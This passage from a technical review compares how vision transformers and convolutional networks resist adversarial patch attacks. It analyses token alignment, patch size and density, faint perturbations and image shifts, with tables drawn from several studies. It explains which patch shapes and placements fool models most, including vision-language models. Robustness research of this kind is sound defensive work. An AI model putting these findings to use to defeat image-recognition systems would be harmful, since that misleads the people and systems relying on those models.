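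The attack was very different from the one Gu and colleagues used. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues designed it in *PatchAttack* (2020) for an attacker who sees the model's output scores but not its gradients. They first used VGG19, an older convolutional network, to make 30 texture images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. During the attack, a second network learns by trial and error where to place a square, which texture to use and which part of it to cut out. It receives a higher reward when the model gives less probability to the correct class. If one square doesn't fool the model, the attacker adds another. Bai and colleagues allowed four squares, covering up to 10% of the image.

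Token alignment probably doesn't distinguish the two attacks. If four equal squares fill 10% of a 224×224 image, each is about 35 pixels wide and covers at least one complete 16×16 token wherever it lies. The attacker therefore controls whole tokens but can fill them only with parts of ready-made textures, whereas Gu and colleagues' attacker can choose every pixel freely.

That restriction makes a large difference. Four aligned patches covering 2% of the image fooled Gu and colleagues' DeiT-small every time, whereas the textures covered up to 10% and left Bai and colleagues' DeiT-small with 47.7% accuracy. The textures may also work better against convolutional networks, since they come from one and Yang and colleagues tested them only on other convolutional networks. CutMix trains a network on images that contain pasted pieces of other images, and Bai and colleagues suggest that it helped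 so much because this gives the network direct practice with the problem.

The two findings are compatible. The ResNet-50 in the matched pair was also trained with DeiT's recipe, which includes CutMix, yet one aligned patch fooled it only half as often as it fooled DeiT-small. Similar training seems to remove the difference for pasted textures, but not for patches that an attacker optimizes with the model's own gradients.

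### Pre-training can matter more than the model family

The widest differences in the New York University follow-up are between models with different pre-training. CLIP models learn to match images with their captions, and Joshi and colleagues used them "zero-shot": the model picks the class whose written name best matches the image, without any training on ImageNet labels. BEiT is a vision transformer that first learns to fill in hidden parts of images, a method called masked pre-training. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

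| Model | Type | No attack | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 66.83 | 1.48 | 0.02 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Transformer | 73.54 | 3.61 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-RN50 | Convolutional | 58.36 | 6.55 | 0.23 |
| CLIP-RN101 | Convolutional | 61.18 | 7.24 | 0.33 |
| BEiT-Base | Transformer | 84.69 | 54.46 | 10.30 |
| BEiT-Large | Transformer | 87.34 | 67.58 | 24.76 |

Architecture alone does not decide the outcome, because models with similar designs can have very different scores. CLIP ViT-B/16 and BEiT-Base are both transformers of about the same size with 16×16 tokens, but their scores differ by 53 points when one token is attacked. CLIP-RN50 scores 32 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 in the same study. CLIP-RN50's lower clean accuracy explains only part of that gap, because one altered square makes it misclassify 89% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, compared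 with 52% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Within CLIP, the convolutional models score 3 to 6 points higher than the transformers with a one-token patch. The matched pairs show an architectural effect in the same direction. However, the CLIP comparison doesn't fully isolate architecture, because CLIP's ResNet-50 replaces the final averaging step with an attention layer and so isn't purely convolutional.

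It is unclear which part of CLIP's training makes it less robust. The CLIP models differ from BEiT in their training images, training task and method of choosing a class. A version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned for classification kept 37.10% against one token, which suggests that the zero-shot method or the lack of ImageNet training contributes to the weakness. The attack also may not have tested the models equally well. Its steps are proportional to the gradient, whose size can differ for CLIP because, unlike an ordinary classifier, it computes class probabilities from similarity scores. CLIP's weakness is clear either way, but a stronger attack might lower BEiT's high scores.

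Joshi and colleagues suggest that masked pre-training protects BEiT by making it less dependent on any single token. This is plausible, since BEiT was trained with some tokens masked, but their experiment to check the idea changed the design of Swin transformers, not the pre-training. The results for the standard ViT-224, which has no masked pre-training, don't support the idea either. ViT-224 was 5 points ahead of BEiT-Base when one token was attacked and level with it at five. BEiT-Large did better than both, but it is a larger model. Testing the explanation properly would require training the same transformer on the same images with and without masking.

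### Newer image encoders

Many current systems use encoders such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from unlabelled images, or SigLIP, which learns from captioned images much as CLIP does. As of December 2026, no published test seems to compare any of them with a similarly trained convolutional network under attack from token-sized patches aligned with the token grid, though there are studies of related questions.

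Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attacked four transformers with 16×16 tokens after fine-tuning them to tell images of people from other images. With the patches, the original DINO missed 99.97% of people, DINOv3 missed 65.17%, and two versions of ViT missed 66.40% and 40.04%. The researchers attribute the gaps to differences in pre-training. However, the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, enough to hide much of a person, and the study had no blank or random patch for comparison. The rates also include people the models would have missed without a patch. For DINOv3, that was about 31% of people in the fine-tuning results, though a second table in the paper implies a much lower figure.

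*Building Trustworthy Vision Transformers*, a student project at Yale by Gani, Phanse and Srikanth, is a little closer to the token experiments. It tested DINOv2, ViT and DeiT on 250 images that each model had classified correctly. Under the simplest attack, which optimized one patch at a random place, DeiT kept 86.4% of its correct answers, DINOv2 69.2% and ViT 50.8%. The strongest attack chose the most sensitive square again at every step, so it could alter several squares in one image. Under that attack, DeiT kept 57.6%, DINOv2 34.0% and ViT 29.2%. DINOv2 came between the two older transformers both times, but the sample is small and the project included no convolutional network.

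The nearest test of SigLIP is part of an attack on robot controllers. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes a single patch, meant to work on many images, optimized against a vision-language model that contains both DINOv2 and SigLIP. The model joins the two encoders' outputs at each of 256 positions, and the attack disrupts the combined result, so the test does not measure how vulnerable SigLIP is by itself.

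## What changes when the attacker's patch is smaller than a token?

An adversarial patch that fills one whole token fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50, even when the two networks had the same training. If complete control of a token causes that disadvantage, the disadvantage should shrink when the attacker controls only part of a token. Several experiments seem to confirm this, but most also reduce the number of attacked pixels. When that number stays fixed and the attacker may spread the pixels over more tokens, transformers don't become safer. In the best of these experiments, the transformer comes out ahead only because the ResNet gets much worse.

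### How far a small patch can move a token's vector

An 8×8 patch sets only 192 of the 768 inputs to a token's linear map, and the clean pixels fix the rest. Let x_A be the attacker's values and x_C the clean ones, and split the learned matrix W in the same way. The token's vector is then

$$z = W_A x_A + W_C x_C + b$$

where b collects the constants, such as the position embedding. The attacker can change only the first term. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the furthest the vector can move in a given direction u (a vector of length one) is at most

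$$\sum_{i\in A}\left|(W^{\top}u)_i\right|$$

This sum has 192 terms for an 8×8 patch and 768 for a full token. If the weights are about equally large across the token, the smaller patch can move the vector only about a quarter as far.

A smaller patch also weakens an attack on a ResNet. The first layer of ResNet-50 uses windows of 7×7 pixels that move two pixels at a time. Away from the image border, a 16×16 patch completely fills 25 of these windows, and an 8×8 patch fills one. An attacker with an 8×8 patch therefore still fully controls one position in the ResNet's first layer, even though the patch is too small to fill a token.

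All of this is inferred from the two designs rather than measured. The patch-size experiments recorded whether the final answer was right, but not how far any token's vector moved.

### Five squares of four sizes

The widest comparison is in the New York University follow-up, where Joshi and colleagues let the attacker change five squares and varied their side from 1 to 16 pixels. The attack was otherwise the same as in their token-budget experiments. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

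| Model | No attack | 1×1 | 4×4 | 8×8 | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-Base | 83.61 | 80.68 | 64.86 | 25.42 | 0.20 |
| ViT-224 | 85.03 | 82.42 | 68.23 | 51.07 | 10.46 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.10 | 74.54 | 46.88 | 22.89 | 4.65 |
| ResNet101-D | 82.10 | 79.17 | 63.44 | 44.65 | 19.28 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 86.72 | 84.31 | 73.36 | 52.71 | 20.10 |

DeiT3-Base leads ResNet-50 by 18 points when the squares are 4×4 and by 2.5 points when they are 8×8, then falls behind somewhere between 8×8 and 16×16. It falls behind ResNet101-D at a smaller size, between 4×4 and 8×8. Its small lead over ResNet101-D on single pixels and 4×4 squares doesn't indicate greater robustness, because the lead is no larger than the gap in clean accuracy. These two networks each lose about 4% of their correct answers to five single pixels and about 23% to five 4×4 squares.

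The patch size at which transformers fall behind convolutional networks depends on the models compared. ViT-224 stays ahead of ResNet101-D up to 8×8 and never falls behind ResNet-50, while ConvNeXtV2-Base beats both transformers in the table at every size. Among the CLIP models, the transformer ViT-B/16 leads the convolutional RN50 by 10 points against single-pixel patches but trails it by 3 points at 4×4. These crossovers don't cluster just below 16×16, as they should if matching the token size were a sharp threshold.

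Joshi and colleagues concluded that transformers can compensate for changes within a token, because the transformers did as well as convolutional networks or better when the squares were smaller than a token. That description is fair for the 4×4 results of most of the plain transformers and the ResNets, but not for the 8×8 results, where the five DeiT3 models score between 8% and 35%, all below ResNet101-D.

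The 2021 study ran the same sweep on 300 images, with similar results. Joshi and colleagues found that DeiT scored 68.77% against 4×4 patches, while ResNet-50 scored 40.53%. At 8×8, DeiT scored 8.31% and ResNet-50 scored 11.96%, a difference that could be due to chance. ResNet-101 was far ahead of both at 8×8, with 38.87%.

Changing the size of the squares also changes their total area and the share of a token that several squares can fill together. Some of the five squares with the largest gradients can lie in the same token. The next table gives the resulting range of possible densities in a token under attack.

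| Side of each square | Pixels changed | Share of the image | Possible density in a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.4% to 2% |
| 4 | 80 | 0.16% | 6% to 31% |
| 8 | 320 | 0.64% | 25% to 100% |
| 16 | 1,280 | 2.55% | 100% |

At 8×8, four of the five squares can together fill an entire token. This may happen fairly often, since neighbouring squares on the same object probably have similar gradients, but neither study reports how the squares were distributed.

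The token-budget results allow a rough check on the effect of area. Five 8×8 squares cover 320 pixels, not many more than the 256 in one whole token. DeiT3-Base kept 44.87% accuracy against one token and only 25.42% against the five smaller squares. ResNet101-D also did worse against the smaller squares, but its lead over DeiT3-Base grew from 10 points to 19. If transformers were protected when the attacker controlled only part of a token, that lead should have narrowed. The extra 64 pixels and the possible clustering make the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that transformers did well in the 4×4 test largely because the attacker had so few pixels, not because the squares were smaller than a token.

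### One patch that shrinks inside one token

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, removed the clustering problem by using a single patch. They put it in the top left corner of the image, so that it always lay inside the first token, and shrank it from 16×16 to 8×8 in steps of two pixels. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a loss that also draws the model's attention to the patch. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

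| Patch | Density | ViT-tiny | ViT-Base | DeiT-tiny | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| 14×14 | 77% | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 24.2 |
| 12×12 | 56% | 0.0 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 39.2 |
| 10×10 | 39% | 5.9 | 22.3 | 38.0 | 52.8 |
| 8×8 | 25% | 34.7 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 65.3 |
| No attack | 0% | 73.6 | 85.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 |

Accuracy recovers gradually as the patch shrinks below the size of a token. A patch covering little more than half of a token still makes ViT-Base misclassify nearly every image. A patch covering a quarter of a token, or 0.13% of the image, makes ViT-Base misclassify 41% of the images it otherwise gets right, and DeiT-Base 20%.

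The two tiny models' token vectors have only 192 entries, so the 192 values in an 8×8 patch could in principle still move such a vector in every direction. Yet shrinking the patch to that size raised DeiT-tiny's accuracy from 0% to 51.2%. The protection therefore doesn't seem to require restricting the directions in which the vector can move, and a limit on how far it can move is a better candidate for the mechanism.

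This sweep doesn't show whether transformers benefit more than convolutional networks from a smaller patch, because Lovisotto and colleagues included no ResNet in it. The smallest patch also has only a quarter of the largest one's area, which would help any network. They did attack a ResNet-50 with a 16×16 patch in the same corner, and it kept 49.0% accuracy. ViT-Base did about as well only when the patch had a quarter of that area.

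### The same number of pixels, spread over more tokens

*Patch-Fool* includes the best control for area. In its Sparse Patch-Fool variant, Fu and colleagues fixed the number of changed pixels and, separately, the number of tokens that could contain them. The attack scores every pixel in the permitted tokens and, at each step, changes only those with the highest scores. It then uses the gradient to update their colours and all the scores, so a pixel left unchanged at one step can be changed later. They ran 250 steps on each of 2,500 ImageNet images. They chose a ResNet's squares by the size of the gradient and a transformer's tokens by how much attention each one drew on the clean image.

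When all the changed pixels had to lie in one token, the robust accuracies, in percent, were:

| Pixels changed | Density | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Base | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.05% of the image) | 10% | 68.99 | 57.01 | 72.96 | 58.57 |
| 50 (0.10%) | 20% | 59.74 | 48.96 | 65.26 | 48.12 |
| 151 (0.30%) | 59% | 26.84 | 30.69 | 41.23 | 29.89 |
| 201 (0.40%) | 78% | 16.63 | 26.52 | 32.13 | 25.12 |
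| 256 (whole token) | 100% | 6.25 | 24.00 | 22.12 | 22.64 |

DeiT-small is 11 points ahead of ResNet-50 when the attacker changes a fifth of the token, and 4 points behind at three fifths. The larger pair crosses much later. DeiT-Base still leads ResNet-152 by 7 points at 78% density, and the two are level when the attacker rewrites the whole token. (An extra loss term that draws attention to the token lowers DeiT-Base to 18.95%.)

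The crossovers come from the increase in density from 59% to 100%, over which the two ResNets lose about 7 points each and the two transformers about 20. Most of the damage to a ResNet has already happened when the attacker controls 59% of the square. This is consistent with the idea that a transformer's clean pixels limit the attack, but the number of changed pixels also rises down the table, so density is not the only thing that varies.

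Fu and colleagues then kept the total at 0.5% of the image, about 251 pixels, but let the attacker's pixels occupy more and more tokens. The table shows the average density if the attacker spreads the pixels evenly over all the permitted tokens.

| Tokens allowed | Average density | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 7.89 | 24.00 |
| 2 | 49% | 6.29 | 13.66 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.61 | 6.93 |
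| 8 | 12% | 1.72 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 6% | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 32 | 3% | 2.08 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 1.5% | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| All 196 | 0.5% | 3.57 | 0.16 |

The robustness ranking of transformers and convolutional networks reverses at about 16 tokens. Fu and colleagues took this as evidence that density is a key factor, with high density hurting transformers and low density hurting convolutional networks.

When the changed pixels may lie anywhere in the image instead of filling one token, ResNet-50's accuracy drops from 24.00% to 0.16%, and DeiT-small's drops from 7.89% to 3.57%. The ranking reverses because ResNet-50 loses much more accuracy, though DeiT-small also does slightly worse. A ResNet is apparently much more robust to damage in one place than to the same amount of damage spread over the image, while DeiT-small has low accuracy in both cases.

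When only 25 pixels are changed, spreading them out makes almost no difference to DeiT-small, which stays between 65% and 69%. ResNet-50 falls from 57.01% with one token to 38.54% with 32, then recovers to 49.20% with all 196.

That recovery shows a weakness in the attack. An attacker who may use every token can repeat any attack that worked with 32, so a perfect attack would never do worse with more tokens available. The search for the best pixels must therefore have missed many successful attacks on ResNet-50. It also missed some on DeiT-small at 251 pixels, where accuracy with all 196 tokens should be no higher than the 1.44% reached with 16. With a perfect attack, the transformer's apparent lead of 3.4 points at the bottom of the table would shrink to at most about 1.4 points, and both networks would misclassify nearly every image.

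Density also can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking can change while density stays the same. Fifty pixels in one token and 201 pixels in four tokens both give an average density of 20%. DeiT-small leads ResNet-50 by 10.8 points in the first case and trails by 1.9 points in the second (7.57% against 9.46%). DeiT-Base's lead over ResNet-152 shrinks from 17 points to 2. As in the token-budget experiments, the transformers' lead shrinks quickly when the attacker reaches more tokens.

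Differences in training could explain part of the transformers' lead at low density. Fu and colleagues attacked the official versions of both families, so DeiT had been trained with heavy data augmentation and ResNet-50 hadn't. When Bai and colleagues gave ResNet-50 similar augmentation, it caught up with DeiT-small under their texture attack. Nobody seems to have repeated the sparse experiment on networks with matched training.

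### Pixels scattered over the whole image

The New York University studies also compared concentrated and scattered changes. In place of one 16×16 square, the attacker could change the 256 individual pixels with the largest gradients, wherever they lay. The follow-up by Joshi and colleagues gives these robust accuracies, in percent:

| Model | One 16×16 square | 256 separate pixels |
|---|---|---|
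| DeiT3-Base | 44.87 | 12.51 |
| DeiT3-Large | 55.27 | 8.58 |
| ViT-224 | 59.46 | 25.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 38.33 | 9.03 |
| ResNet101-D | 54.53 | 33.78 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 64.47 | 44.77 |

The separate pixels did more damage to 21 of the 23 models, transformers included; the two exceptions were the smaller ConvViT hybrids. For an ordinary vision transformer, then, changing 256 separate pixels is more harmful than changing a whole token. A whole token is still the most harmful compact shape that anyone has tested at that size, which matters if the attacker needs a patch that could exist as a single object.

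These results are consistent with Sparse Patch-Fool's finding that scattering doesn't protect transformers, but the ranking differs. ResNet101-D's lead over DeiT3-Base grows from 10 points to 21 when the pixels are separate, and DeiT3-Large goes from level with ResNet101-D to 25 points behind. DeiT3-Base stays ahead of ResNet-50, but its lead shrinks from 6.5 points to 3.5. In the 2021 study by Joshi and colleagues, ResNet-50's lead over DeiT grew from 2.6 points to 9.3. If low density favoured transformers in general, all of these gaps should have shifted towards the transformers.

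The attacks may explain the difference. The New York University attack chooses its pixels once, from the gradient on the unaltered image, and stops after 100 steps. Sparse Patch-Fool revises its choice during a run of up to 250 steps. It left ResNet-50 with 0.16% accuracy, compared with 9.03% under the simpler attack. A better search might therefore have lowered the ResNets' scores in the follow-up. The follow-up also used a ResNet-50 with 80.10% clean accuracy, compared with 76.15% for the one in *Patch-Fool*. The higher accuracy suggests a newer training recipe, which may also have made the model harder to fool.

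*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) provides a further test of how much density matters. The attack covers about 1% or 2% of an image with thin strokes, each a rotated rectangle of a single colour. The attacker can see the model's output scores but not its gradients. The attack adds strokes one at a time, keeping the best of 25 random proposals, and later replaces individual strokes when a new one works better. A stroke one pixel wide covers less than a tenth of any token, though several strokes may cross the same one.

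The strokes' low density did not consistently favour the transformer, ViT-B/16, over ResNet-50. At 1% coverage, the strokes fooled ViT-B/16 on 95.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 92.8%. At 2%, the rates were 95.2% and 98.4%, respectively. All these rates are close to the maximum, so they reveal little about which model is more robust. The gap was much wider when the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class using strokes only six pixels long. At 1% coverage, this worked on 69.6% of images for ViT-B/16 and 31.8% for ResNet-50.

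Gupta and colleagues list similar success rates on the two networks for an attack that uses one solid patch to force a chosen wrong class, 9.2% on ViT-B/16 and 10.8% on ResNet-50. They took those figures from an earlier paper, and the two networks were not trained the same way, so the comparison is not a strict control. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that sparse changes favour transformers.

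### Faint changes to whole tokens

An attacker can also partly control a token by changing all of its pixels only slightly. Fu and colleagues tested this with Mild Patch-Fool, which keeps every colour value within a fixed distance of the original. The limits below are in grey levels out of 255, and the robust accuracies are in percent.

| Model and tokens attacked | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | No limit |
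|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small, one | 66.83 | 60.62 | 45.83 | 30.77 | 14.50 | 6.25 |
| ResNet-50, one | 51.16 | 43.71 | 35.18 | 29.17 | 24.64 | 24.00 |
| DeiT-small, four | 28.33 | 7.25 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50, four | 15.02 | 5.85 | 2.44 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 1.04 |

With one token, DeiT-small is 16 points ahead of ResNet-50 when the attacker can change colours by eight grey levels, and falls behind between 64 and 128 levels. With four tokens, it falls behind between 16 and 32. The pattern resembles the one for density. The damage to ResNet-50 levels off once the attacker can change colours by about a quarter of their full range, while the damage to DeiT-small keeps growing.

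The researchers also limited the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all the attacked tokens. DeiT-small again led under tight limits and fell behind under loose ones. Spreading the change over more tokens again did not protect DeiT-small. Under a limit of 2, it kept 41.23% when the attacker could change only one token and 3.77% when the attacker could divide the change among four. ResNet-50 fell from 29.21% to 3.04%.

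The lead at eight grey levels conflicts with Gu and colleagues' results for matched pairs of models, in which DeiT-small had no such lead under the same limit. In their smaller pair, the transformer was clearly less robust. A 16×16 patch fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 3.1%.

Differences in training are a more likely reason for the conflict than differences in scoring, since only the matched pairs had the same recipe. Scoring can't explain it, because the transformer still does better when the one-token results from Fu and colleagues are converted to fooling rates using clean accuracy (about 16% for DeiT-small and 33% for ResNet-50). The choice of token may also matter, because Fu and colleagues targeted the most promising square in each image. In their tests without a limit on strength, this helped the attacker more against ResNet-50 (24.00% accuracy, against 31.57%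 for a random square) than against DeiT-small (6.25% against 7.41%). The one-grey-level test in the 2021 study by Joshi and colleagues also found no clear difference between the families with one square, so the evidence that transformers resist faint patches better comes mainly from networks with unequal training.

Tests with larger faint patches could in principle connect these results to the early whole-image tests, in which transformers did at least as well as convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues enlarged the patch to 112×112 pixels, or 49 tokens, and then to the full image. The 112×112 patch fooled DeiT-small on 100% of images and ResNet-50 on 98.3%, and the full-image attack fooled both every time. At those sizes, attacks limited to eight grey levels succeed too often to separate the networks. Repeating the sweep on the matched pairs with a limit of one grey level would better show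 whether the transformers regain their lead, and at what patch size.

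## Does the patch have to sit exactly on the token grid?

The patch has to sit exactly on the token grid only if the attacker moves it after making it. A patch optimized for one token loses nearly all its effect on a vision transformer when it moves by a single pixel. A patch optimized at the misaligned position does somewhat less damage than an aligned patch at a typical position. An attacker who can search for the best position doesn't need alignment.

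### Moving a finished patch

Karmon and colleagues had already found that a one-pixel shift disables a patch made for a convolutional network. Gu and colleagues repeated the test on their matched pairs. They optimized 16×16 patches on single tokens, then moved them across the image without changing their pixels. The fooling rates after the move, in percent, were:

| Model | 1 pixel | 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 1 pixel on both axes | 16 pixels on both axes |
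|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 2.54 | 29.15 | 18.19 | 2.11 | 21.23 |
| DeiT-small | 0.27 | 8.43 | 4.26 | 0.21 | 4.97 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The first three columns show moves along one axis, and moves along the other axis gave almost the same rates. On DeiT-tiny, a patch moved by a whole token is more than ten times as effective as one moved by a pixel. On the ResNets, a finished patch is nearly useless anywhere but its original place.

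Moving the patches by one whole token removed about six-sevenths of their effect on DeiT-small, which they had fooled 61.5% of the time at their original positions. Gu and colleagues describe the patches as still highly effective after such a move, which is generous, at least for this model. A finished patch needs to be aligned with the token grid, but that isn't enough to preserve most of its effect when it moves.

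The patch embedding explains why 16 pixels do less harm than one. Let x_{r,c} be the patch's value at row r and column c, and let W_{r,c} be the weights that the model applies to that place inside a token. (The formula treats the three colours as one to stay short.) With b for the constants and e_j for the position embedding of token j, an aligned patch produces the vector

$$z=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16}W_{r,c}\,x_{r,c}+b+e_j$$

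If the patch moves right by 16 pixels, the double sum stays exactly the same and only e_j changes, to the embedding of the next token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby positions have similar embeddings, which may be why the patches do better after 16 pixels than after 32. If the patch moves right by one pixel, the original token's vector becomes

$$z'=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\left(W_{r,1}\,u_r+\sum_{c=1}^{15}W_{r,c+1}\,x_{r,c}\right)+b+e_j$$

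where u_r are the original image pixels that the patch no longer covers. The attacker still controls 240 of the token's 256 pixels, but each value now meets the weights for the place to its right. In a smooth picture this would hardly matter, because neighbouring values are nearly equal. An optimized patch usually looks like static, so the new sum can be completely different.

The grid can also affect a transformer when there is no attacker. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the grid's starting point as a source of instability when ordinary images shift slightly, and averages the model's predictions over several grid offsets to counter it.

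A ResNet also repeats its calculations at regular intervals, but coarser ones of 32 pixels, because its layers halve the width and height of the feature map five times. Yet even when the patches moved by exactly 32 pixels, they fooled the ResNets less than 1% of the time. This is probably because a ResNet's filters mix the patch with the surrounding pixels from the first layer on, and those pixels change when the patch moves. In a vision transformer, by contrast, a token's vector depends on nothing outside the token until the first attention layer.

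### Large patches lose their effect too

A misaligned 16×16 patch doesn't completely fill any token, so the results above could reflect a loss of control. A test with patches of 112×112 pixels, in an appendix by Gu and colleagues, helps rule this out. These are the fooling rates, in percent, after moves along one axis:

| Model | 4 pixels | 16 pixels | 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 12.75 | 54.0 | 30.75 |
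| DeiT-small | 5.25 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.25 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 6.0 |

Every rate is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests a sample of about 400 images, so differences of one or two points mean little. After a move of four pixels, the patch still completely fills 42 tokens, down from 49, which gives the attacker full control of them. But its pattern no longer matches the embedding weights, and the patch fools DeiT-small no more often than it fools ResNet-50.

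Moving the large patches four pixels weakened them more than putting them on different images did, on both DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny. When Gu and colleagues put the patches on other images, presumably at the same positions, the patches fooled DeiT-small 13.4% of the time and DeiT-tiny 21.5% of the time.

### Shifting the whole image

Moving a finished patch across an image uncovers one part of the picture and hides another. Shifting the whole image avoids this, because the patch keeps the same neighbouring pixels.

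Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, ran such a test on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used faint changes to the whole image instead of patches. After the attack, they shifted the image, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge. In one example with LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose tokens are 14 pixels wide, a three-pixel shift restored the correct answer, but a 14-pixel shift did not.

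The same pattern appeared when Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on questions about text in images. Most shifts that were not multiples of the token width weakened the attack substantially, but accuracy dropped again when the shift was exactly one or two token widths. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed fairly stable. Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B showed the same drops, so the effect isn't confined to the classifiers of 2021. But the test included no convolutional network, so we can't tell from it how much of the sensitivity is specific to transformers.

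Chen and colleagues then optimized attacks against images with a known shift and tried each one at other shifts. The attacks were strongest when the two shifts matched. A shift therefore seems to protect the model mainly because the attack was optimized for a different one, and an attacker who knows the new alignment can optimize for it instead.

Even a finished attack can still work when it is misaligned with the token grid. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, built a defence on the shift results from Gu and colleagues. Their system uses DINOv2 to find defective products. It scores eight views of each image, one unshifted and seven shifted by up to seven pixels on each axis, and takes the median score.

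On one standard collection, faint changes to the whole image reduced the system's chance of ranking a defective product above a normal one from 97.5% to 25.8%. The shifted views alone raised it to only 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The median mostly reflects misaligned views, so the attack must still have had much of its effect on them. Faint changes across a whole image may depend less on the grid than a patch optimized for one token does.

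### Optimizing the patch where it lies

Gu and colleagues also optimized 16×16 patches at random positions. DeiT-small's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, a much smaller drop than when they moved a patch after optimizing it.

They state that the transformer was still more vulnerable than the ResNet, but they give no ResNet figure for random placement. A ResNet has no token grid, so ResNet-50's 30.6% from the aligned test is a reasonable substitute. It may be slightly too low, because ResNet-50 is harder to fool near the edge of the image, and random patches lie at the very edge less often. With that figure, the gap between the networks shrinks from 31 points to 17, so exact alignment would account for a little under half of DeiT-small's disadvantage.

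Random placement is a fairly mild misalignment, because a randomly placed patch covers, on average, 56% of the token it overlaps most. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, a 12×12 patch covering 56% of one token and nothing else reduced ViT-Base's accuracy to 6.3%, so it is unsurprising that randomly placed patches remain effective.

Croce and Hein used a stricter form, with each misaligned patch centred on a point where four tokens meet. (One caption gives the overlap as 4×4 pixels, but a 16×16 patch centred there covers 8×8 pixels of each token.)

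The search uses APGD, a gradient attack that shortens its steps when progress stalls. It first runs 20 steps at every position, then 480 more at the fifth of positions with the highest loss. The attacker selects this fifth separately for aligned and misaligned patches, which leaves about 39 of the 196 aligned positions and 34 of the 169 misaligned ones.

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly with patches at every position tried. On 1,000 ImageNet images, aligned and misaligned patches each reduced DeiT-small's robust accuracy to 0%. ResNet-50's was 1.8% against misaligned patches and similar against aligned ones.

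Misaligned patches were slightly more effective against XCiT-small, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers. Its robust accuracy was 6.7% against aligned patches, 4.9% against misaligned ones, and 4.1% against both kinds combined. These figures imply that 26 images withstood only the aligned patches and eight withstood only the misaligned ones. If the two kinds were equally strong, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. The misaligned attack also had fewer positions to choose from, which makes its advantage slightly more notable.

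XCiT's convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring tokens, so a patch that touches four tokens may be more effective there than one that controls a single token. Croce and Hein conclude more broadly that attackers should prefer to cover several tokens when a network splits its input into separate squares. The results for XCiT-small support this, but on DeiT-small the two kinds of patch worked equally well.

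### How loss and accuracy can disagree

In a separate test, Croce and Hein ran 100 steps at every position and mapped the loss each patch reached. Despite the tie on DeiT-small, aligned patches reached much higher losses on that model than misaligned ones. On ResNet-50 and XCiT-small, the two kinds looked about the same.

The attack maximizes the margin loss, which compares the score s_y of the correct class with the highest score of any other class:

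$$L=\max_{k\neq y}s_k-s_y$$

The model misclassifies the image as soon as L is above zero. Suppose that aligned patches typically reach a loss of 12 on some image and misaligned patches reach 3. Both fool the model, so the image counts once against its robust accuracy in each test. Robust accuracy takes no account of how far the loss goes past zero. It also ignores how many positions succeed, since one is enough:

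$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{share of images with }\max_b L_b\le 0$$

L_b is the loss that the attack reaches at position b. A map of this loss shows how well the attack does at each position, but robust accuracy depends only on the position where the attack does best.

A score of 0% for both kinds of patch doesn't prove that they are equally strong, because neither score could go any lower. A difference can still show up under a weaker attack, such as the random-placement test, which gives the attacker one position per image instead of a choice of about 170. In that test, aligned patches fooled DeiT-small 13.6 percentage points more often than unaligned ones. An attack that succeeds at nearly half of all positions will usually succeed somewhere on an image when the attacker is free to search.

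For an ordinary vision transformer, alignment probably makes a typical optimized patch stronger, but the only evidence is one fooling rate and a set of loss maps, both from versions of DeiT-small. There is much stronger evidence that finished patches are sensitive to alignment. This sensitivity appears in two transformers and at two patch sizes, and the whole-image shifts in *SmoothShift* show a similar dependence on the grid.

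### Patches that work at any position

An attacker with a printed patch can't control where it will fall on the grid. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, argued that earlier attacks were impractical in the physical world because they required perfect alignment. (This is not the Shao who led the 2021 study of whole-image attacks.) This is true of finished patches, but the random-placement test had already shown that an attacker can optimize a patch for a misaligned position. That attack still needed a new patch for every image and position, so Shao looked for a single patch that would work on any image at any position.

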